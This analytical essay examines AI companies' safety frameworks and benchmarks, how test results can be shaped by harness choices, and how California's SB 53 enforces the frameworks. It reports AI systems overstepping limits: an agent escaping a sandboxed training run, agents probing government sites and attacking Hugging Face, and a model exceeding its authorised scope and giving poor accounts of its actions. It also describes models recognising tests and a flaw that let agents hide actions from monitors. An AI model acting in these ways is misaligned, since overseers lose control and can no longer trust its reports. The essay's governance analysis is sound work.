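# Industry-Written AI Safety Frameworks and Shared Benchmarks: How Far They Bind and How They Are Gamed

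## Safety frameworks and shared benchmarks: what they are and who writes them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Two examples are the Preparedness Framework from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Each company wrote its own framework and can amend it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models from different developers. University groups, non-profit institutes and companies write benchmarks, and a developer usually runs them on its own models and publishes the scores.

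The binding force of a self-written rule is how much it constrains the company that wrote it. This depends on how precisely the rule defines what the company must do, how hard it is for the company to change, whether others can enforce it, and whether it changes the company's conduct when compliance puts the company at a disadvantage. A rule can lose force through narrowing or gaming, without anyone openly breaking it. Narrowing means reducing what the rule requires, through its wording, scope or interpretation. Gaming means meeting the letter or the measure of the rule while defeating its purpose.

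### Origins

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models for security risks before release, both in-house and with outside experts. Researchers have since scored how well the companies kept these promises. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 19, 2023. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI (2023) published its first framework, marked "Beta", on December 18 and presented it as another way of meeting the July commitments. The framework graded four kinds of risk, including cyberattack and persuasion, on a scale from low to critical, using thresholds that OpenAI called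 speculative. With safeguards in place, OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below, and would further develop only those that scored high or below.

The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with a framework by November 2025, a number that had more than doubled within the year. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI have all published one. Most risk management in the industry remains voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law. OpenAI (2026) now keeps a separate document for California's SB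 53 and the EU Code of Practice.

The frameworks change often. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was working on a replacement.

### The parts of a framework

A framework has four parts: a capability threshold, an evaluation, a safeguard and a decision-maker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out all four fairly clearly.

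A capability threshold is a described level of ability that triggers duties. OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without help. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement. These thresholds are described in prose and don't specify a score that a model must reach.

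So the company needs a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model has reached the threshold. It can't test a model on a working power grid, so it relies largely on proxy evaluations, which measure a stand-in for the real capability. OpenAI runs automated tests of this kind, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the level described. It can add "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outside evaluators.

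A safeguard is a measure meant to keep a capable model from causing harm. Examples include limits on who gets access, monitoring of use, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. Until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough at Critical, its rule is to halt further development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges the company's measures by stage: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model internally, and protection against misuse after release.

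The decision-maker is whoever decides whether a threshold has been crossed, whether the safeguards are sufficient, and whether the model can be released. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or their designee decides.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, includes a table that lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The policy doesn't specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, because Anthropic doesn't think the field can do that yet. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

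Some of its thresholds are nonetheless quite exact. Anthropic counts the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

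Frameworks can also contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer respond to rivals' actions by relaxing its safeguards or by continuing when it would otherwise pause. OpenAI's framework has one that applies only under certain conditions.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark also has four parts: a task set, a scoring rule, a harness and a reported number. Suppose a university group collects 500 real faults from public software projects as its task set. The group writes hidden checks for each fault, and its scoring rule gives a model one point if the repaired program passes all of them. To attempt the repairs, the model needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can open files and run code. The reported number is the model's score, say 70%.

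All four affect the result. If the model's training data included the faults and their repairs, which is called contamination, the score partly measures memory. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. The reported number also depends on how many tries the tester allows. Bengio and colleagues give an example from security testing, where attackers who slip hidden instructions into a model's input still succeed about half the time if they get ten tries. If the tries were independent, with a chance p of success on each, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, which makes p about 7%. A report could accurately give either figure for the same model, and a reader who sees only one can't work out the other without knowing the number of tries.

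A public benchmark normally comes with fixed tasks and a scoring rule, but the developer of the model being tested often chooses the harness, the number of tries, and whether to publish the results. When a company builds its own dangerous-capability evaluation, it controls all of these.

### One model, from test to release

A hypothetical company that follows version 2 of OpenAI's framework would write the High threshold for cybersecurity itself, and its advisory group would approve the account of possible harm behind that threshold. Before testing a model, the company would also have to judge whether the framework covers it. The framework covers new frontier models that the company plans to release, as well as some updates and internal systems. The advisory group decides doubtful cases.

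The company then runs its cyber test. Suppose the test consists of 100 simulated networks to break into, with 60 successes as the indicative threshold. The company chose both the test and the threshold, and it now measures the result.

That result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, training and time. OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best harness available, and it treats any single result as a lower bound. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another problem, which better prompts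 may not fix. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Our model breaks into 64 networks, which is above the pass mark, but the score doesn't automatically oblige OpenAI to do anything. Staff put it into a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. This leaves the decision to the company, but there is a decent reason for the latitude, since breaking into 64 simulated networks may not show much about how the model would do against real ones with human defenders.

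If the group finds that a model has crossed the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists how the model could cause severe harm, the measures against each harm, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group must then decide whether the measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk. OpenAI gives examples of suitable safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist, so here too the company judges its own precautions. The group may recommend release, more testing, or stronger safeguards.

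Management then decides. It may reject the recommendation or act without the group's participation. It also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A board committee can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them, which is the only formal check above the chief executive. If the release goes ahead, the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's test results and safeguards that may omit sensitive details. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and when such testing is available and feasible.

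A process that runs almost entirely inside one company can still produce an unwelcome result. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on internal tests from the preceding few days and on expert assessments.

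In November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction. They also show that a developer can treat a threshold as met because of a forecast, with no test result that an outsider could check. Anthropic had already conceded in February that ruling out this kind of threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

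### Opposite incentives

Test results are still the usual trigger for a framework's duties, so whoever controls the test influences what the company has to do. This is why frameworks and benchmarks belong in one inquiry. If the company had given the imagined model weaker tools or less time, so that it broke into 55 networks instead of 64, the advisory group could have concluded that the model was below High and recommended no further action, even though the framework itself had not changed.

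A developer also wants different things from different tests. A high score on a public coding benchmark helps to sell the model. A high score on a danger test brings safeguards, delay and possibly a halt. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. The price of delay is harder to state, but Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about postponing a training run by at least six weeks for safety work. He called this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. (He also said that no incident had forced the delay, so the case shows what waiting costs a developer and not what a threshold compelled it to do.)

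The two kinds of test can draw on the same skill. A model that is good at finding and repairing faults in software is likely to be good at finding faults to exploit, and OpenAI reported Astra's advances in coding and cybersecurity together. Yet the company has a strong commercial reason to build the best harness it can and allow plenty of time for the coding benchmark, and to stop early on the cyber test.

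That doesn't prove that any particular company stops early. A developer has its own reasons to want the truth about a dangerous model. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical cyber model, and missing such an ability would be a disaster for the company as well as for others. Strong cyber results can also attract customers who defend networks. But the incentive gives outsiders a reason to compare how a developer tests different abilities. If it reports its coding score with an elaborate harness and many tries, and its cyber score with a plain harness and one try, the cyber score deserves less trust.

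## What it means for a self-written rule to bind, and how far the promises were kept

A framework can bind a company even when that company writes the threshold, runs the test and decides on the release. But binding force consists of four properties, and a rule can have one without the others.

A rule is definite if someone who knows the facts can recognise a breach. If a company promises to publish its test results on the day it releases a model, readers can check that day whether it has. But if it promises "appropriate precautions", two people who both know what precautions it took can disagree about whether it kept its word.

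Fixity means that the author can't change the rule at will. A rule has almost no fixity if management can rewrite it in an afternoon, and more if changing it requires a board vote, a notice period or another party's consent.

Outside enforcement means someone other than the author can act on a breach. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses three conditions from the political scientist Mark Bovens: an independent body can see what the company did, make the company justify it, and impose consequences. He rates AI companies' voluntary commitments as "failing" because he finds that they meet none of the three. The rating is one analyst's judgment, and statutes that refer to the frameworks may change it.

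The last property is that the rule makes the company do something it would otherwise have preferred not to do. Keeping a promise to announce a new model's abilities is weak evidence of this, since the company would announce them anyway for marketing.

A rule can meet some of the four without meeting the others. A company can write a definite rule and delete it just before it would apply. A legislature can pass a rule that companies cannot change and courts can enforce, but word it so loosely that nobody can prove a breach. And a vague policy that the company can amend and nobody enforces can still change what the company does if its staff take it seriously, although outsiders will have a hard time showing that it did.

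### Commitments, forecasts, practices and disclosures

Frameworks mix commitments with other statements, such as forecasts and descriptions of current practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes examples of all three. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, commits to annual outside audits of its compliance, so a year without one would be a breach. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected audits of its security measures to include independent checks of its risk assessments. This is a forecast, so if the audits turned out differently, Anthropic would have been wrong but would not have broken a promise. Google DeepMind's statement that it is "actively researching approaches" to the risk of losing control over AI systems describes current practice. The statement would be false if no such research were going on, but Google DeepMind could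 later stop the research without breaching a commitment.

A system card is mainly a disclosure. It can mislead readers about a past test, but it doesn't commit the company to running the next one. Some sentences look like commitments but only grant permission. For example, xAI writes that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of what it publishes, which it was already free to do.

Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. The framework was still a draft until August, when xAI published the final version. A critic can therefore call the missing card a broken promise, while a defender can say that a draft describes what a company intends to promise later.

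### Why a promise to oneself is weak

Thomas Hobbes stated the basic difficulty in *Leviathan* (1651): whoever can bind can also release, so a person bound only to himself isn't bound.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why anyone would want to be bound. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this will expect him to fight. Losing the option helps the general, provided that the enemy can see the loss and the general can't undo it. A promise has to convince a partner instead of an enemy. Schelling pointed out that a company's liability to lawsuits, which looks like a burden, lets it borrow money and sign contracts, because few people would deal with a company they couldn't sue. A developer that wants governments or rivals to rely on its promise to stop at some threshold could likewise make that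 promise enforceable in court.

The social theorist Jon Elster described the mechanism more precisely in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. For Elster, self-binding is an act at one time that makes a later act more likely, and it must work through some causal process in the outside world, so a firm resolution doesn't qualify. If the chief executive can override a framework, or the company can rewrite it, the company can release itself. Anthropic needed only to publish a new version of its policy in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause unilaterally.

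Elster later had doubts about applying the idea to groups, observing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. This fits AI companies fairly well. A framework may restrain a product manager who wants to skip a test even if it does little to restrain the leaders who control it. Some companies also divide the power to amend their frameworks. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the board had to approve changes and the company had to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. These requirements make the policy harder to change, though both bodies belong to the same company.

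Reputation can supply some of the outside enforcement that a self-written rule lacks. Suppose a company would gain g by breaking a promise, but would lose L in customers, recruits and political goodwill if outsiders concluded that it had broken it. Let q be the chance that they would conclude this. If the company cares only about these gains and losses, it keeps the promise when q × L is greater than g. For example, if an early release is worth $100 million and the loss of trust would cost $300 million, the company keeps its promise only if q is above one in three.

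Vague wording lowers q, because outsiders can't punish a breach they can't recognise. Announcing an amendment lowers L, because a company that changes its rule in public looks less dishonest than one that breaks it in secret. The promise to halt a dangerous but valuable model is the hardest to secure by reputation, because g is largest then. Schelling proposed breaking a large promise into a series of small ones, so that each party would always lose more if the series ended than it could gain by cheating at one step. A duty to publish test results with every release is roughly such a series, whereas a duty to stop at the brink of catastrophe applies only once.

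A developer should still be able to change its framework. A company that wrote its rules in 2023 knew little about the models of 2026, and a rigid rule could force it to halt because of a bad test or to keep running an obsolete one. It is reasonable to require only that changes take time and that the developer publish its reasons for them.

### How definite the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI came closest to measuring definiteness. They scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and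 risk governance covers who decides and who checks the decision.

Each criterion gets a mark from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment), and a commitment worded with "may" gets a lower mark than one worded with "will". One researcher marked the first three dimensions and another marked governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 marks for consistency. The authors published a quotation and a reason for every mark, so companies can dispute specific marks.

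The marks are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The authors disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The results by dimension also include a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best mark anyone earned on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
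|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

The medians are too close together to identify a best or worst dimension, but the top scores differ much more. Governance has the highest top score, perhaps because banks and airlines worked out long ago what a risk committee or an internal audit should look like, and AI companies only need to copy them. Risk analysis has the lowest. Ten of the twelve companies score below 22% on it, and the authors call it the weakest area across the industry.

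Ten of the twelve companies score 50% or more for setting out how they decide whether to proceed or stop, but all twelve score below 25% for defining how much risk they will accept in terms an outsider could verify. The frameworks therefore make it fairly clear who will decide, but say little about which result would oblige that person to refuse. They use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without stating how to determine whether a given risk qualifies. Most use "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such vague commitments make it difficult to predict a company's decisions, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or determine whether it has kept its word.

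Part of this result follows from the scoring method, which penalises discretionary language by design. The paper acknowledges that low marks may be natural in a young field, and that flexible wording suits a document meant to help a company learn. Such wording is much less suited to a document meant to hold the company to account. The peer ceiling, 54% overall, is some evidence that firmer promises are feasible, since it contains only promises that companies have already made. But 16 of the 65 best marks came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models may give up little by promising a great deal.

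The study also measures only what companies wrote. A company could set its thresholds far too high and still earn marks for having them, while another could have excellent safeguards that it left out of its framework. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta (21%) scores just above Google DeepMind (20%) in this study, but the scorecard AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and model documentation, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

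### What companies did about the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies had kept their commitments. Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 made the same eight commitments, which the researchers split into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company scored one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

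Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. Because both applied the same criteria, their initial disagreement on about one in four pairs is a rough measure of how indefinite the commitments are.

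The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic with 80%. Apple did worst with 13.3%, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The averages for single commitments vary even more widely. Content provenance, the promise to label AI-made sound and images as such, averaged 92.2%. The promise to protect model weights averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

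The provenance figure somewhat overstates the industry's compliance, since half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Among the eight that did, the average was 83.9%, still higher than for any other commitment. Companies did well on this promise because users can see a label and because an industry coalition, C2PA, had already developed a standard for one. Six of the eight companies sit on C2PA's steering committee.

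Protecting weights is expensive, customers can't see it, and companies have a legitimate reason not to describe it to potential thieves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company scored zero if the researchers found no public proof, so it may still have guarded its weights, and the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. Still, each indicator was met by at least one company without any obvious harm to its security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

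Scoring from public information can also be too generous, because a company may earn a point for conduct that is doubtful on the whole. Meta received its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation.

A high score is also weak evidence that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, but the companies that signed first may have been those whose practices already fitted the text. To show that companies acted against their own interests because of the promise, one would need to know what each would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements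 require companies to report this.

### The Seoul deadline

The pledge that companies made at Seoul was easier to check, at least in its demand for a published framework by the Paris summit. Several companies finished close to the deadline. Meta published on February 3, 2025, a week before the summit opened. xAI had a draft out that month. Besides the twelve companies that published, Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not done so when they wrote: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI and Mistral AI, whose home city hosted the summit. (The total exceeds the original sixteen because some companies joined the pledge later.)

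So about a third of these eighteen companies missed a deadline that was clear and easy to meet. The pledge carried no penalty. It also set a low bar for quality, since Cohere's framework, which scored 8%, met the duty to publish as fully as Anthropic's did. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, had not published frameworks either, but they had not signed the pledge and so were not bound by it.

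### Three decisions that carried a cost

The strongest evidence that a framework binds would be a company acting against its own interest because of it. Three decisions might qualify, but each has other possible explanations. An incident may have alarmed the staff, lawyers may have worried about liability, or the company may have judged the product not worth selling. To separate these explanations, one would want to know whether an earlier text required the act, exactly when the company gave the order, and what it did in similar cases where only one of the motives was present.

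#### Anthropic's stricter safeguards, May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter tier of safeguards in its policy at the time. These included filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tighter protection of the model's weights. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, as it could for earlier models, though it hadn't concluded that the model had done so.

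The framework explains this decision well. Anthropic had defined the tier and the threshold beforehand, and its actions matched the text. On the same day, it also released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older standard. Management, legal climate and competitors were the same for both launches, so the different treatment is hard to explain except by what Anthropic believed each model could do. The laws that now refer to frameworks are a poor explanation because they came into play after the launches. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and California's SB 53 became law that September.

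Anthropic gave up relatively little to comply. The filters use computing power and sometimes block innocent questions, but the company still released its best model. It had also revised the policy earlier that month, and according to Rost, outside observers thought the changes weakened several commitments. Internal records could show whether Anthropic's security on launch day would have met the older wording, and whether the company would have postponed the launch if it hadn't. Without those records, the case shows that the framework shaped the safeguards, but not that it could have stopped the release.

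#### OpenAI's training pause, September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run that should have had no internet access used a gap in the network controls to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company made repairs and resumed training on October 1.

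Accounts differ on when the pause began. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. If so, political embarrassment or legal exposure is a plausible motive, particularly as OpenAI had thought the incidents serious enough to warn the agencies. But OpenAI says that training resumed 11 days after the pause began, and 11 days before October 1 is September 20, the day of the escape. If OpenAI's count is right, the pause began five days before the disclosure, and the escape is the better explanation. A dated internal order would show which account is correct.

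The framework explains less, because the company attributed this pause to a containment failure rather than a capability threshold. The company's condition for restarting was that it be "confident" in additional safeguards, which was about as indefinite as the wording that Stelling and colleagues criticise.

OpenAI had a more exact rule outside the framework, which it introduced in August after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. As Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule, monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff who can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false must pause the run immediately. If the rule covered the September run, the alert came in time but the stop came roughly two hours too late. The rule may not have covered that run, however. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*,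 a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that the monitoring applied to tool-using training for models at or above the level of one called Sol, and OpenAI described the model that escaped only as a research model. Even so, outsiders can ask the company a precise question about the 30-minute limit, which they can't do about the word "confident".

The pause came at a bad time commercially for OpenAI. 刘 had reported in August that investors were disappointed with the company's revenue growth and that its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion in a quarter. The same article mentions a suspicion, voiced online about an earlier pause, that laboratories might use "safety" to explain away training runs that were going badly. Outsiders can't rule this out, although training logs from before September 20 could do so if they showed that the runs were on course.

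Outsiders also could not confirm that OpenAI had met its own condition before it restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of the restart to October 23, three weeks after the event. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had described vulnerabilities they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

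#### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. This was a different model from the one that had escaped eight days earlier.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but Jain said that training a model to push through obstacles can also train it to push through limits. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous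 version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

The "bar" Jain referred to isn't obviously in the framework. OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas, and none of them covers a habit of exceeding instructions. There may be an indirect connection, because OpenAI had already placed the earlier GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it is harder to argue that the safeguards on such a model are sufficient when a successor strays from its instructions. But Jain spoke of a shortfall in alignment and did not say that the model had crossed a threshold.

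Commercial judgement explains the decision nearly as well. A business that hands its files to an agent wants the agent to stop where it was told to and report honestly afterwards, so a model that does neither is a defective product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI also kept some of the value of its work, because it plans to refine the underlying model for future versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Recent incidents probably mattered too, since agents had already broken into other organisations' systems and another accident would have had more serious legal and political consequences. The timing counts against a commercial explanation, because the news came out a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would normally prefer to have something to launch.

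OpenAI could make the case much easier to judge by publishing the two evaluations, both models' scores, and the pass mark with the date it was set. The date would help show whether OpenAI applied an existing rule or used its discretion after the test. A record of earlier models that missed the same pass mark when customers were keen to have them would be even more informative.

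## Laws that oblige a developer to follow its own framework

Since January 2026, California has been able to seek a fine from a large AI developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. The state requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework, but leaves most of the content to the company. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties that the state can enforce. It also spares legislators from deciding how to test a model's ability to attack computer networks, a decision they would probably make badly.

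New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union imposes duties that apply regardless of what a company has promised.

### Enforced self-regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called this technique "enforced self-regulation" in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a rule written for a whole industry fits no single company well and goes out of date while officials negotiate the next one. A company knows its own operations and can revise its rules faster. They also expected breaches of a company's specific rules to be easier for prosecutors to prove than breaches of a general standard.

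Under this proposal, a regulator would review the rules each company wrote for itself and send back weak ones. A company that submitted nothing acceptable would face a harsher standard written by the state. Inside the company, a compliance group would do most of the inspecting, and its head would have a legal duty to tell the regulator if management overruled the group. Government inspectors would check the group's work. Public-interest groups would see the same information as the regulator and could go to court if the regulator failed to act.

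Ayres and Braithwaite warned that under their own scheme, companies might write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law. The main protection against this was approval of the rules by the regulator, which neither American statute requires.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers must have a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

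The framework must address catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

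A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting capability thresholds and testing for them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models
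- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The list covers subjects fairly thoroughly but sets almost no standards for them. A developer must describe its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but writing that it consults them "where appropriate" would arguably meet that requirement.

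#### The duty to comply, and to tell the truth

The statute requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Before 2026, a company that promised outside testers four weeks with every new model and then gave them two risked little more than criticism. Now the Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty without having to prove that the shorter test caused harm.

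A separate ban prohibits any frontier developer, large or small, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The ban doesn't cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who said that monitoring was switched on, and sincerely believed it but never asked, would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

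With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

#### Changing the framework

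SB 53 makes a framework only slightly harder to change. The company must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need permission or have to announce the change in advance. A company could amend a rule on March 1 and publish the amendment on March 31. The statute doesn't make clear which version binds the company between those dates.

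The justification carries some legal risk, though. If a company publicly said it dropped a test because the test was unreliable, but internal messages showed it did so because of a rival's launch, the Attorney General could argue that the company had made a misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

#### Incidents and whistleblowers

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will see only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

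The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 could easily fall outside every category except deception, because there have been no reports that it injured anyone or did damage on the scale of $1 billion. Whether it qualified as deception under the definition would depend on what the agents did to deceive OpenAI and how much more dangerous that made them.

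The whistleblower rules protect "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the statute. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the complaints with directors every quarter, though they need not show a director any complaint about that director.

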